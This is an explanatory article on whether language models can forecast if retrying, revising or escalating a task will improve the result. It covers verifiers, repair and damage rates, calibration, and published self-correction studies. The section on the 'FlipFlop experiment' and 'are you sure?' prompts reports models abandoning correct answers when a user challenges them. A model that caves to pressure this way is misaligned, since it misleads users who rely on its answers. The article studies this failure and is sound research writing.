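# Can AI models predict whether retrying or self-correcting will help?

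## The choice between keeping, revising, retrying and escalating

Software built on a language model can usually attempt a task more than once. It can keep the first answer, ask the model to revise it, discard it and retry, or escalate the task to someone else. Choosing well requires predicting what another attempt would produce. This prediction is different from confidence in the first answer, though people often treat the two as the same. Research on it goes by names including self-correction, repeated sampling and selective prediction, and much of the vocabulary comes from older statistical work on evaluating probability forecasts.

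A coding agent might have to fix a login page that accepts an empty password, a bug used as an example in Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The agent reads the authentication code, edits one file and runs the project's tests, which pass. The patch may still be wrong, perhaps because it accepts a password made only of spaces, which no test tries. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a reviewer in a similar position, with passing tests and a compact list of changes. The reviewer may not be able to tell from the available record whether the tests exercised the behaviour that matters, or whether another run would have produced the same result.

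The agent can submit the patch as it stands. It can revise the patch, which means writing a new answer with the earlier one in view. It can make a fresh attempt (researchers also call this resampling), starting again from the original code without seeing the earlier patch. "Retry" here covers both revisions and fresh attempts. The agent can escalate by passing the task, or just the decision, to a human or a stronger model. It can also give up and report that it has no solution.

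In practice, retrying and revising can overlap. Anthropic's *Best practices*, the guide to its coding agent Claude Code, advises users who have corrected the agent more than twice on the same issue to clear the conversation and write a better prompt, because failed approaches clutter the text the model is working from. This is nearly a fresh attempt, but the new prompt includes what the user learned from the failures.

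### Why a second attempt differs from the first

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. *Adaptive Inference-Time Compute* (Manvi, Singh and Ermon, 2024) gives the standard formula, in which the probability of token i is exp(z_i/γ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens, where z_i is the token's score and γ is a setting called the temperature. The software draws a token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. If there were only two tokens, with scores 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one would have an 88% chance of being drawn at temperature 0.5, 73% at 1 and 62% at 2.

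When a model retries a task, one different token sampled early on can change everything after it, so a second attempt at fixing a login bug might edit a different file. Near temperature zero, the model almost always picks the top-scoring token, so a retry mostly reproduces the first attempt. A revision can still come out differently, because the model's input now includes the old answer.

An agent is a model that acts through tools, reading files and running commands over many steps, so one attempt may take an hour. The harness is the ordinary program around the model that feeds it inputs, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. It can also enforce rules regardless of what the model outputs. For example, Claude Code lets users install a script, called a "stop hook", that runs a check whenever the agent tries to finish and sends it back to work if the check fails. If the hook blocks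 the agent from finishing eight times in a row, the harness lets the turn end anyway. Here the harness controls whether the agent retries, without any forecast of whether another attempt will help.

### What a verifier changes

The script needs a verifier to call, which is anything outside the answering step that checks an answer, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a second model. Without one, as Anthropic puts it, "looks done" is the only signal available, and the user has to catch every mistake.

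With a good verifier, the harness can discard failed attempts, so the only loss is the effort of making them. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right, from precision, which here means how often the system can pick out the right attempts. A proof checker picks them out automatically, so every gain in coverage improves the results.

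If a first patch and an independent fresh attempt at the same bug each have a 60% chance of being right, replacing one with the other without a verifier leaves the chance at 60%. A perfect verifier would raise it to 84%, the chance that at least one of the two is right. The second attempt is equally good in both cases, but without a verifier somebody has to choose between the two answers, and the extra attempt doesn't help if they can't tell which is right.

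Most verifiers are imperfect. Tests, for example, pass some bad patches and fail some good ones. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, expresses the chance of success as the probability that a correct candidate exists times the probability that the system selects it if it exists, and derives an exact formula for a simple case. In this case, each attempt at a task is right with probability p, independently of the others. The verifier accepts right answers with probability τ and wrong ones with probability f, and the harness submits one of the accepted answers at random. An attempt is both right and accepted with probability a = τp, and the verifier accepts an attempt, right or wrong, with probability s = a + f(1 − p). After N attempts, the chance of submitting a right answer is (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N).

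With p = 0.3, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, one attempt succeeds 27% of the time. Ten attempts succeed 78% of the time, although the chance that at least one of the ten is right is 97%. More attempts can't raise the success rate above a/s, about 79%, because the verifier also accepts some wrong patches. So predicting how much retrying will help partly means predicting how well the verifier will work.

A second model can also act as verifier, but Anthropic warns that a reviewer prompted to look for gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound.

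*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines intrinsic self-correction as a model's attempt to correct its answer using only its own capabilities, without test results, tools, retrieved text or any hint that the answer was wrong. Even a hint can give away the answer. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) gives the example of a yes/no question, where a model told that "yes" was incorrect has only one answer left. Hints also protect right answers, because if the experimenter stops the process as soon as the answer matches the official key, the model never revises a correct one. Huang and colleagues also ask why a model able to correct itself didn't give the right answer in the first place.

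### Three predictions that people run together

Deciding whether to retry involves three separate judgments. Error detection is judging whether the existing answer is wrong. Fixability is whether the same model would correct a wrong first answer on another try. Deciding whether the improvement is worthwhile requires a gain forecast, which is a prediction made before the retry of how much it will improve the result, and an estimate of everything the retry would use up or put at risk. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) distinguishes the first two judgments: an uncertain answer may stay wrong after another pass, while a confident answer may already be right, so that revising it risks needless damage.

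A model can detect that its answer is probably wrong and still be unable to correct it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a model three times for Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if it knew the date. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Birthdays are arbitrary, so a model can't work out one it never learned. Even a model with excellent error detection, which assigned a 99% chance to its date being wrong, would have no better date to offer, and a new guess would have about a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

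A model might give its login patch an 80% chance of being right. If a fresh attempt has the same chance independently, and a reliable test suite can choose between the two, one retry raises the chance of a correct patch to 96%. That is a gain of sixteen points, compared with about a quarter of a point for the birthday answer, which is almost certainly wrong. A rule of "retry when unsure" would direct retries to the birthday question, where they help much less.

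Average success rates aren't enough to predict whether retrying will help, either. Suppose two models each solve half of their tasks on the first attempt. The first has an independent 50% chance of success on every attempt at every task, so a second attempt with a perfect verifier raises its success rate to 75%. The second always solves the easy half and never solves the hard half, so it stays at 50% however often it retries.

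Retrying also takes compute and time, though for agents these may not be the biggest drawbacks. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) examines what happens when a call to an outside tool times out and the agent can't tell whether the action went through. If the agent retries, it may repeat the action, such as making a payment twice, but if it doesn't, the action may never happen. A retry is safe if there is proof that the first call never ran, or if the tool honours an idempotency key, which is a label that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out again.

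Revision also makes some correct answers wrong. Zhang scores a revision policy by counting the wrong answers it corrects, then subtracting λ times the correct answers it spoils and a penalty for compute. Before the compute penalty, a policy that corrects six answers in a hundred and spoils two scores 4 at λ = 1 and 0 at λ = 3.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a threshold for when an agent should escalate to a human. If the agent's probability estimates are accurate, it should escalate whenever its chance of being right falls below 1 − c_l/c_w, where c_l is the cost of the human's time and c_w is the cost of acting on a wrong answer. If a wrong answer costs four times as much as the human's time, the threshold is 75%.

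That rule compares only acting and escalating, and allowing a retry can change the best choice. Suppose using a human's time counts as a loss of 1 and an error as a loss of 4, and a patch has a 60% chance of being right. Submitting it has an expected loss of 1.6, so escalating is better. But if a retry would raise the chance to 90%, submitting afterwards would have an expected loss of 0.4, and retrying is the best choice as long as the retry itself adds less than 0.6. The agent can't tell from its confidence in the first patch, however accurate, whether a retry would help this much.

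### Calibration and AUROC

All of these rules take probabilities as inputs, and there are two ways for the probabilities to be bad.

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If it gives each of ten patches an 80% chance of working and eight work, it is calibrated on those ten, but if only five work, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Under the 75% threshold above, a model that overstates its chances by 15 points will act on answers whose true chance of being correct is only 60%.

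AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence scores rank correct predictions above incorrect ones. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) explain it as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect prediction are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often that bet wins. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For example, if two right answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.2, the right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four right–wrong pairs (all except 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 0.75.

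A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to rank its right answers above its wrong ones, and vice versa. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence on every question. Its calibration is nearly perfect, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to redo. Every pair of a right and a wrong answer is tied, and ties count as one half, so its AUROC is 0.5. A model that reports 99% confidence on all its right answers and 98% on all its wrong ones has an AUROC of 1, but it is badly calibrated because every answer it gives 98% confidence is wrong.

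The reverse case is much easier to repair. Anyone with a record of past answers can map 99% and 98% onto more accurate figures, and a mapping that preserves their order doesn't change AUROC, which depends only on order. No such mapping can help the model that reports 30% on everything, because every answer would still get the same figure. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes the difference as knowing the average error rate versus knowing which specific answers are errors.

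An AUROC also depends on what counts as a positive case. The same confidence score can rank wrong answers below right ones almost perfectly and still do no better than chance at identifying which wrong answers another attempt would fix. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a simulated forecaster that uses only the difficulty of each question, not the answer, yet does well on both calibration and ranking. Its scores contain no information about whether a particular answer should be replaced.

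### Testing a forecast about an attempt that may never happen

A gain forecast compares what would happen if the model tried again with what happens if it doesn't. Manvi and colleagues ask the model, "Would you do better if you started over?", and derive the correct reply from comparisons between pairs of answers that the same model produced. A tie counts as "no" because starting over would not have improved the answer.

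An evaluation therefore has to include the second attempt even where the model would have chosen to stop. Otherwise the outcomes of those attempts are missing, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have turned up in court, which is the outcome a risk score is supposed to predict. The logs of an agent that retries only when its confidence is low have the same gap. They contain no second attempts for its confident answers, some of which are wrong but fixable, and some of which are right but would become wrong if revised.

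*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) describes a fair way to test a recovery step on an agent partway through a task. The experimenter stops the run and continues it as two copies from exactly the same state, only one of which applies the recovery step. If both copies succeed or both fail, recovery didn't change the outcome. If only the copy with recovery succeeds, that counts as a rescue, and if only the other succeeds, it counts as harm. Counting the four outcomes separately matters because a small net effect can come from a method that rarely changes the outcome or from one that rescues and harms in nearly equal numbers.

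Running every branch can take a lot of compute. A standard remedy is to run second attempts on a random sample, with known odds of selection, and weight each result by the inverse of those odds. For example, if the experimenter retries one in ten of the answers that the model would have kept, each of those retries counts ten times. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) lists the requirements for doing this when the model uses tools. The saved snapshot has to reproduce the environment exactly, the log has to record the selection odds accurately, and the experimenter has to freeze the predictor before collecting the outcomes used to evaluate it.

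## How repairs and new errors add up

Most research on second attempts is based on two calculations. One describes fresh attempts with a perfect verifier, where extra attempts can only improve the result. The other describes revision without a verifier, where each round corrects some wrong answers and makes some right ones wrong.

### Fresh attempts with a perfect verifier

If every attempt at a task succeeds independently with the same probability p, then K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. A perfect verifier finds any success among them, so the chance of solving the task within K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 0.2, this is 49% for three attempts and 89% for ten.

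The formula applies to a single task, and p varies between tasks. Suppose a model has p = 0.8 on half of its tasks and p = 0.05 on the other half. Ten attempts would solve 70% of the tasks, including nearly all the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. Putting the model's average p of 0.425 into the formula would instead predict 99.6%.

Each failure is evidence that a task is hard. Out of 1,000 tasks, the first attempt fails on 100 easy ones and 475 hard ones, so the next attempt at a failed task has an 18% chance of success, compared with 42.5% for the first attempt. After a second failure, 20 easy tasks and 451 hard ones remain, and the chance drops to 8%. An agent that doesn't know whether its task is easy should therefore lower its forecast after each failure. The failures don't change any task's p, so an agent that already knew its task was easy could still expect an 80% chance after two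 failures.

*More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that after n failures, tasks with success probability p keep a fraction (1 − p)^n of their original weight. If p follows a beta distribution across tasks (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with parameters α and β), the chance that the next attempt succeeds is α/(α + β + n). When α = β = 1, every value of p is equally common, and the chance falls from 1/2 at the start to 1/3 after one failure and 1/12 after ten.

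This mixture also explains why returns diminish so slowly on benchmarks. On a single task with p = 0.5, each extra attempt halves the chance of still having no solution. If all values of p are equally common, the share of tasks still unsolved after K attempts is 1/(K + 1), so getting from 10% unsolved to 1% takes about ten times as many attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found that when small language models attempted 128 mathematics problems, failure fell exponentially on each problem but only as a power of K across the whole set, because a few problems had tiny success rates. They also proved that the power law appears only if the distribution of p has the right shape near zero. What a large number of retries can achieve therefore depends on the tasks that the model almost never solves.

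Real software tasks vary this much in how likely a model is to solve them. When Brown and colleagues ran a coding model on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports and feature requests from GitHub, it solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250. If every issue had had a 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, ten attempts would have solved about 82%.

In the example above, a task that has failed once has an 18% chance of being solved on the next attempt, compared with 42.5% for an untried task, so an agent with a queue of tasks should try an untried one next. Meir and colleagues prove that the best policy built from independent attempts is to try every task once, discard the solved ones and repeat with the rest. The proof also holds for imperfect verifiers, as long as the rates of wrongly rejecting and wrongly accepting answers add up to less than one. On SWE-bench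 Lite, staying with each task until it was solved took 17 to 36 times as many attempts as this policy to solve the same number of tasks. That is a weak baseline, since most harnesses eventually give up on a task.

### Revision without a verifier

Without a verifier, the model revises its right answers along with its wrong ones. The repair rate, r, is the share of initially wrong answers that a revision makes right. The damage rate, d, is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong. If A is the accuracy before revision, then

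change in accuracy = (1 − A) × r − A × d.

If a revision step repairs 20% of wrong answers and damages 3% of right ones, a model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 10 points from repairs and loses 1.5 to damage, ending at 58.5%. A model that starts at 90% gains 2 points and loses 2.7, ending at 89.3%. The second model loses accuracy at the same rates because it starts with fewer wrong answers to repair and more right answers to damage.

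Revision raises accuracy when (1 − A) × r is greater than A × d, which rearranges to

r/d > A/(1 − A).

The ratio r/d must exceed 1 at 50% accuracy, 3 at 75%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. If r is 20% and d is 3%, the ratio is about 6.7, which is enough at 75% accuracy but not at 90%. If a spoiled answer matters λ times as much as a corrected one, as in Zhang's scoring rule, the threshold is multiplied by λ. At λ = 3, the same rates are worthwhile only below 69% accuracy. The inequality also applies when a harness interrupts an agent partway through a task, since the interruption can rescue a failing run or ruin a good one.

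The same formula applies to a fresh attempt that replaces the old answer. On a task with success probability p, the new attempt repairs a wrong answer with probability p and damages a right one with probability 1 − p. The expected repairs and damage cancel, so replacing a patch that has a 60% chance of being correct with another such patch leaves the chance at 60%.

If the model keeps revising and the rates stay the same, accuracy moves towards the level where repairs and damage balance, which is r/(r + d). With r = 20% and d = 3%, this is 87%. A single revision also breaks even at this level, so accuracy rises if it starts below 87% and falls if it starts above. Each revision multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − r − d, which is 0.77 here.

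| Rounds of revision | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 58.5% | 89.3% |
| 2 | 65.0% | 88.8% |
| 5 | 77.0% | 87.8% |
| 10 | 84.2% | 87.2% |

### Tests over repeated rounds

In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this geometric convergence and tested it on eight models and eight datasets covering mathematics, code, general knowledge and other tasks. For five rounds, they asked each model the question again and showed it its previous answer. They predicted the accuracy curve from the starting accuracy and the two rates, all estimated from a single round, and measured accuracy followed it closely.

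In a more demanding test, they planted right and wrong answers so that Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, began at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% accuracy, and then let it revise. All six runs converged to about the same accuracy, as the formula predicts, so even the run that began at 100% got worse.

Yang and colleagues also simulated a perfect verifier by stopping the revisions as soon as an answer was right. This sets the damage rate to zero, and accuracy after t rounds becomes 1 − (1 − r)^t × (1 − A). If the starting accuracy A and the repair rate r both equal p, this is the formula for t + 1 fresh attempts.

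Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, arrived at the same inequality by treating revision as a feedback loop. The same model judges the answer and revises it, so a fault in its judgement affects both steps. Across seven models and three datasets of mathematics and commonsense questions, they found that a damage rate of about 0.5% separated helpful from harmful revision. Of the three models below that rate, OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini was unchanged. The other four, including GPT-5, lost accuracy.

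The 0.5% boundary depends on the model's accuracy and repair rate. With a repair rate of 10%, a model at 95% accuracy breaks even at a damage rate of about 0.5%, while a model at 50% accuracy improves at any damage rate below 10%.

Liu and Meng then changed the damage rate directly by prompting GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before revising it. The damage rate fell from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. At a 2% damage rate, a loss that large must have built up over several rounds. This is better evidence than a comparison between models, because only the prompt changed. With no damage, the change in accuracy is (1 − A) × r, so a model that rarely repairs its errors can gain very little. Liu and Meng suggest that raising the repair rate probably requires training.

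### Rates vary by question and by round

Yang and colleagues' formula for a single question needs only modest assumptions, mainly that the model sees its latest answer but no earlier ones. Applying it to a whole dataset also requires the average rates to stay constant from round to round. They found these rates nearly constant for Llama3-8B-Instruct, but there is reason to expect the repair rate to fall.

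Suppose that half of a model's wrong answers each have a 40% chance of being repaired in a revision, the other half have no chance, and revision introduces no new errors. The first revision repairs 20% of the errors. A larger share of the remaining errors can't be repaired, so the second revision repairs only 15% of them, and the third repairs about 11% of those still left. For the same reason, a failed fresh attempt lowers the chance that the next one will succeed. A forecast that kept the repair rate at 20% would be too optimistic, and the prediction that a perfect verifier eventually brings accuracy to 100% holds only if every wrong answer has some chance of being repaired.

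*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* (2026) followed GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as they repaired their own programs in response to feedback. A failing program was 36 times as likely to recover if another first attempt at the same task had passed. The first revision produced 53% of the total improvement in tests passed. When the model saw only a critique, it repeated the same wrong program for ten attempts in about 38% of the cases that never recovered.

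Repair and damage rates also depend on the kind of task. Figures from Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, imply that Claude Haiku 4.5 repaired 74% of its errors and damaged none of its correct answers on logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to check. On hard multiple-choice reasoning questions, the figures imply that it repaired 20% of its errors and damaged 38% of its correct answers. The rates also vary with the model's accuracy. Li (2025), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found that a weaker model repaired 26.8% of its errors and a stronger one 16.7%, perhaps because the stronger model's remaining errors were harder. A better model may therefore need a higher ratio of repair to damage while having a lower repair rate.

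### Predicting one set of tasks from another

The change-in-accuracy formula always holds on a sample where the outcomes are known. It becomes a prediction when someone measures the rates on one set of tasks and applies them to another. Reitich (2026) used small open models to study when such predictions are accurate in *Correction and Corruption*.

Measuring how often revision repairs wrong answers and spoils correct ones requires knowing whether each answer was correct before and after revision. Huang and colleagues reported that GPT-4 fell from 191 correct answers out of 200 to 183 after revising. Reitich points out that GPT-4 could have repaired none of its 9 wrong answers and spoiled 8 correct ones, or repaired all 9 and spoiled 17, so the repair rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

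Repair and damage rates also depend on the procedure, including what information the model receives. In one experiment, a model solved 500 arithmetic problems, then solved them again after being shown another model's worked solutions. When Llama 3.2 was shown Mistral's solutions, it corrected 32 of its 81 errors but spoiled 114 of its 419 right answers, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Mistral was shown Llama's solutions, it corrected 263 of its 327 errors and spoiled 10 of its 173 right answers, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. Llama's repair rate was 40% and its damage rate was 27%, but it started with so many more right answers than errors that its accuracy could rise only if the repair rate was more than five times the damage rate.

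Adding information to a prompt can lead a model to break more working programs, even when the instructions stay the same. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. The model broke 28 of them, but it broke 100 when the prompt also included material from Mistral.

Reitich measured the rates of repairs and new errors on two batches of generated arithmetic problems, then used them to predict final accuracy on a third. The problems were split equally among five levels of nesting. When the third batch had the same mix, a single pair of average rates predicted accuracy with an average error of about 0.8 percentage points. When the test set contained only one level, the average error rose to 7.1 points, or 3.8 with separate rates for each level. The overall prediction had been accurate partly because prediction errors at different levels cancelled out.

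Ordinary questions aren't labeled by difficulty, so Reitich looked for other features that predicted the rates of repairs and new errors. The test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with one model writing two answers and another choosing between them. Of six features, the number of sentences in the question worked best. Accuracy rose for questions of up to five sentences but fell from 53.7% to 51.5% for longer ones. The longer questions had the lowest starting accuracy, so the average rates would have predicted the largest gain for them, more than 4 points. The evidence is weak, because the drop amounts to three questions out of 134 and Reitich picked the feature after comparing all six. Still, it suggests that revision may not help most on the kinds of questions a model answers least accurately.

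Combining rates from separate steps also assumes that the next step depends only on whether the current answer is correct. But one wrong answer may be easier for the next model to fix than another. Reitich tested a sequence in which Mistral answered, answered again after seeing Llama's solution, and passed the result to Qwen 2.5 to check and fix. Multiplying the average rates for the two steps overestimated final accuracy by 12 points on pairs of linear equations and by 11 on the most deeply nested arithmetic. Using separate rates for each type of problem cut these errors to 2 and 6 points. Rates measured one step at a time can therefore give a reasonable first estimate for a longer process, but the whole process still needs to be tested.

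### Whether to revise, and which answers

A designer can use average rates to decide whether to include a revision step, without predicting the outcome for each answer. In Reitich's arithmetic experiment, the measured rates predicted that showing Mistral's solutions to Llama would do harm at every level of nesting. Leaving the step out avoided an average loss of 20 points on new problems.

Average repair and damage rates don't show which answers to revise. If a model with 90% accuracy, a repair rate of 20% and a damage rate of 3% revises all of its 1,000 answers, it corrects 20 of the 100 wrong ones and spoils 27 of the 900 right ones, for a net loss of 7. Revising a random half would halve that loss on average. Revising only the 20 answers that would be corrected would raise accuracy to 92%, but that requires knowing which 20 they are.

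Error detection can help because it changes the accuracy of the group that the model revises. Suppose a detector flags 60 of the 100 wrong answers and 90 of the 900 right ones. Accuracy in the flagged group is 60%, well below the 87% break-even point, so at the usual rates revision corrects 12 answers and spoils about 3. But a detector that finds errors equally well could lead to a net loss if the flagged errors are mostly on questions the model can't solve and the flagged right answers are ones it easily abandons. With a repair rate of 5% and a damage rate of 10% in this group, revision would correct 3 answers and spoil 9.

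The expected gain from revising a single answer is (1 − q) × r − q × d, where q is the chance that the answer is right, and r and d are now the chances of repair and damage for that answer. Two answers can both have q = 50%. If one has a 40% chance of repair and a 2% chance of damage, revising it raises its chance of being right by 19 points. If the other has a 2% chance of repair and a 10% chance of damage, revising it lowers its chance of being right by 4 points.

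## Revising an answer without an outside check

In 2023 several research groups reported that language models could improve their answers by reviewing them. Researchers usually prompted the model three times. They asked it a question, then asked it to look for problems in its answer, and finally asked it to answer again using that review. Huang and colleagues recount that one group reported gains of about 7% on GSM8K and 15% on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Another method, Self-Refine, raised a model's score on a writing task from 44% to 67%.

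### Where the early gains came from

Huang and colleagues reran several of these experiments and traced the gains to how the experiments were set up. In some, the experimenters had used the official answers to stop the revisions as soon as the model was right. Under this setup, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7% in at most two revisions. Replacing the revisions with random guesses would have raised it to 87.9%, because each question has five options and two guesses among the four untried ones would correct half of the errors.

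Without the official answers, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell to 38.1% after one revision and was 41.8% after two. GPT-4 solved 8 fewer of 200 GSM8K problems after one revision, and another 5 fewer after a second. None of the four models ended above its starting accuracy on any test. Huang and colleagues tried three review prompts on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, and accuracy fell with all of them.

The Self-Refine gain came instead from stating the task more clearly in the review prompt. The task was to write a short text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt didn't clearly ask for all of them, but the review prompt asked which were missing. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts before any revision, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

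"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" compared debate between copies of a model with majority voting, using nine answers for each method. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that criticised one another's solutions over two rounds scored 83.0% on the GSM8K maths benchmark, while a majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) describes the "FlipFlop experiment", in which ten models answered classification questions and a simulated user then challenged every answer, right or wrong. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers and lost 17 percentage points of accuracy. All ten lost accuracy, even though each changed a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. GPT-4, for example, changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Because 88% of its initial answers were right, it changed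 about nine right answers and three or four wrong ones per hundred questions.

### A request to reconsider can imply a mistake

People rarely ask "are you sure?" about an answer they believe, and a model trained on human text may treat the question as evidence of an error. *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024) argued that Huang and colleagues' prompts had caused much of the harm in this way. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered "field" to a CommonSenseQA question about where to find a snake in tall grass. When asked to find problems with this answer, it pointed out that snakes also live in forests, and when asked to improve the answer, it switched to "tropical forest". It kept "field" when the prompt asked only whether that was the most appropriate answer.

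Liu and colleagues then compared three sets of prompts on the whole dataset. Asking GPT-3.5 to find problems lowered its accuracy from 75.9% to 66.3%. A prompt that said the answer could be correct or incorrect lowered it to 72.6%. A neutral prompt that avoided both words left it at 76.0%, one more correct answer out of 1,221. Across all their datasets, the neutral prompts raised the average accuracy of four models by 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points. The neutral wording prevented most of the loss of accuracy but produced few extra corrections. They ran these tests at temperature zero because GPT-3.5 revised its answers less well at higher temperatures.

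Other experiments had similar results. Accuracy fell by 7 points when Laban and colleagues asked models "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and by 23 when they said "I don't think so, are you sure?" Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for revising the same first answers to BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. The instructions ranged from strongly encouraging models to keep their answer to strongly encouraging them to change it. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. When pushed harder to change, models corrected more wrong answers, but the increase in right answers changed to wrong ones was larger.

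An instruction can also prevent damage by stopping a model from revising at all. In some GSM8K runs, Zhang told the model to keep its previous answer unless it could identify a concrete contradiction. One model, OLMo-3-7B, kept every answer that the scoring program could read, so it got 533 of 1,319 problems right both before and after.

### Mixed results across 82 combinations of model and task

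More recent results are less consistently bad than those from 2023. Zhang tested 29 models with publicly available weights on BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause, though not every model on every task. Corr2Cause tests whether a model can tell if a causal claim follows from a list of correlations. Revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

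Accuracy can rise sharply even when a model changes a large share of its right answers to wrong ones. Llama-3.1-8B rose by 25.5 points on GSM8K, from 17.4% to 43.0%, by correcting 381 of its 1,089 wrong answers. It also changed 44 of its 230 right answers to wrong ones, a damage rate of 19.1%. This had little effect on its overall accuracy because it had so few right answers to begin with. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which started at 79.5%, also lost 44 right answers, but it had 1,049 of them, so its damage rate was only 4.2%, and it gained 6.5 points.

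A net loss can likewise include useful repairs. On BoolQ, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 122 wrong answers but changed 159 correct answers to wrong ones. With a way to tell which revisions to accept, it could have gained almost 4 points instead of losing 1.

Some of the large gains may have little to do with models noticing their mistakes. The starting scores on GSM8K are surprisingly low for several models. Qwen2.5-7B got 21.7% of its first answers right in Zhang's test, but 83.6% in a test by Liu and colleagues. One of the GSM8K runs that Zhang describes in detail limited each answer to 256 tokens, which leaves little room to work through a problem. If other runs had similar limits, a second pass could help by giving the model more room.

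Corr2Cause has a different weakness, which is that a model can apparently score well by giving the same answer to nearly every question. Three models scored exactly 84.77% on their first answers, which suggests that each of them did this. A prompt that pushes a model towards the common answer can therefore raise its score. Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 56.1% to 83.7% after revision, and the published figures aren't enough to tell whether it reasoned better or just chose the common answer more often.

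### Deciding from the first answer whether to revise

Zhang also built a gate, a small statistical model that uses the first answer to predict whether the language model should revise it. Its inputs include the probabilities the language model gave to "yes" and "no", the answer's length, and whether the answer followed the required format. Zhang trained the gate on questions with known answers, recording which revisions had repaired an error and which had caused one. The gate runs before the revision is generated, so it forecasts whether revising will help, and skipping a revision saves computation.

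A gate is useful only if it beats both keeping every answer and revising every answer. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B started at 80.8%, fell to 72.3% when it revised everything, and reached 86.0% with the gate. The revisions the gate allowed corrected 276 wrong answers and made 106 correct answers wrong. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B reached 43.6% with the gate, only 0.6 points higher than when it revised everything, so nearly all of the gain came from revision rather than the gate.

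Gates can also block good revisions. On Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy by 27.6 points, but with the gate it stayed at its initial 56.1%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy on the same task rose from 66.6% to 77.8% when it revised every answer, but only to 71.3% with the gate.

| Task | Revising everything lowered accuracy | Gate beat both fixed policies | Median gain from gate over keeping every answer |
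|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 20 of 28 | 19 of 25 | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 10 of 28 | 5 of 28 | 0.1 points |
| Corr2Cause | 9 of 26 | 5 of 25 | 0.3 points |

The median gains are much smaller than the 5-point gain for Qwen2.5-7B. What the gates detect is also unclear. A simpler gate that used only the answer's format had a median gain of 0.4 points on BoolQ, almost as much as the full version. It may have worked mainly by finding answers that the scoring program couldn't read, rather than reasoning errors. Zhang tested the two kinds of gate on partly different sets of models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

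In practice a designer would choose, for each model and task, whether to keep every answer, revise every answer or use the gate. Zhang's procedure, which also made this choice, selected the gate in 24 of 28 cases on BoolQ. On GSM8K, however, it selected keeping every answer in 6 cases, revising every answer in 11 and using the gate in 11. The selected policy still did worse than the first answers in 10 of the 82 combinations.

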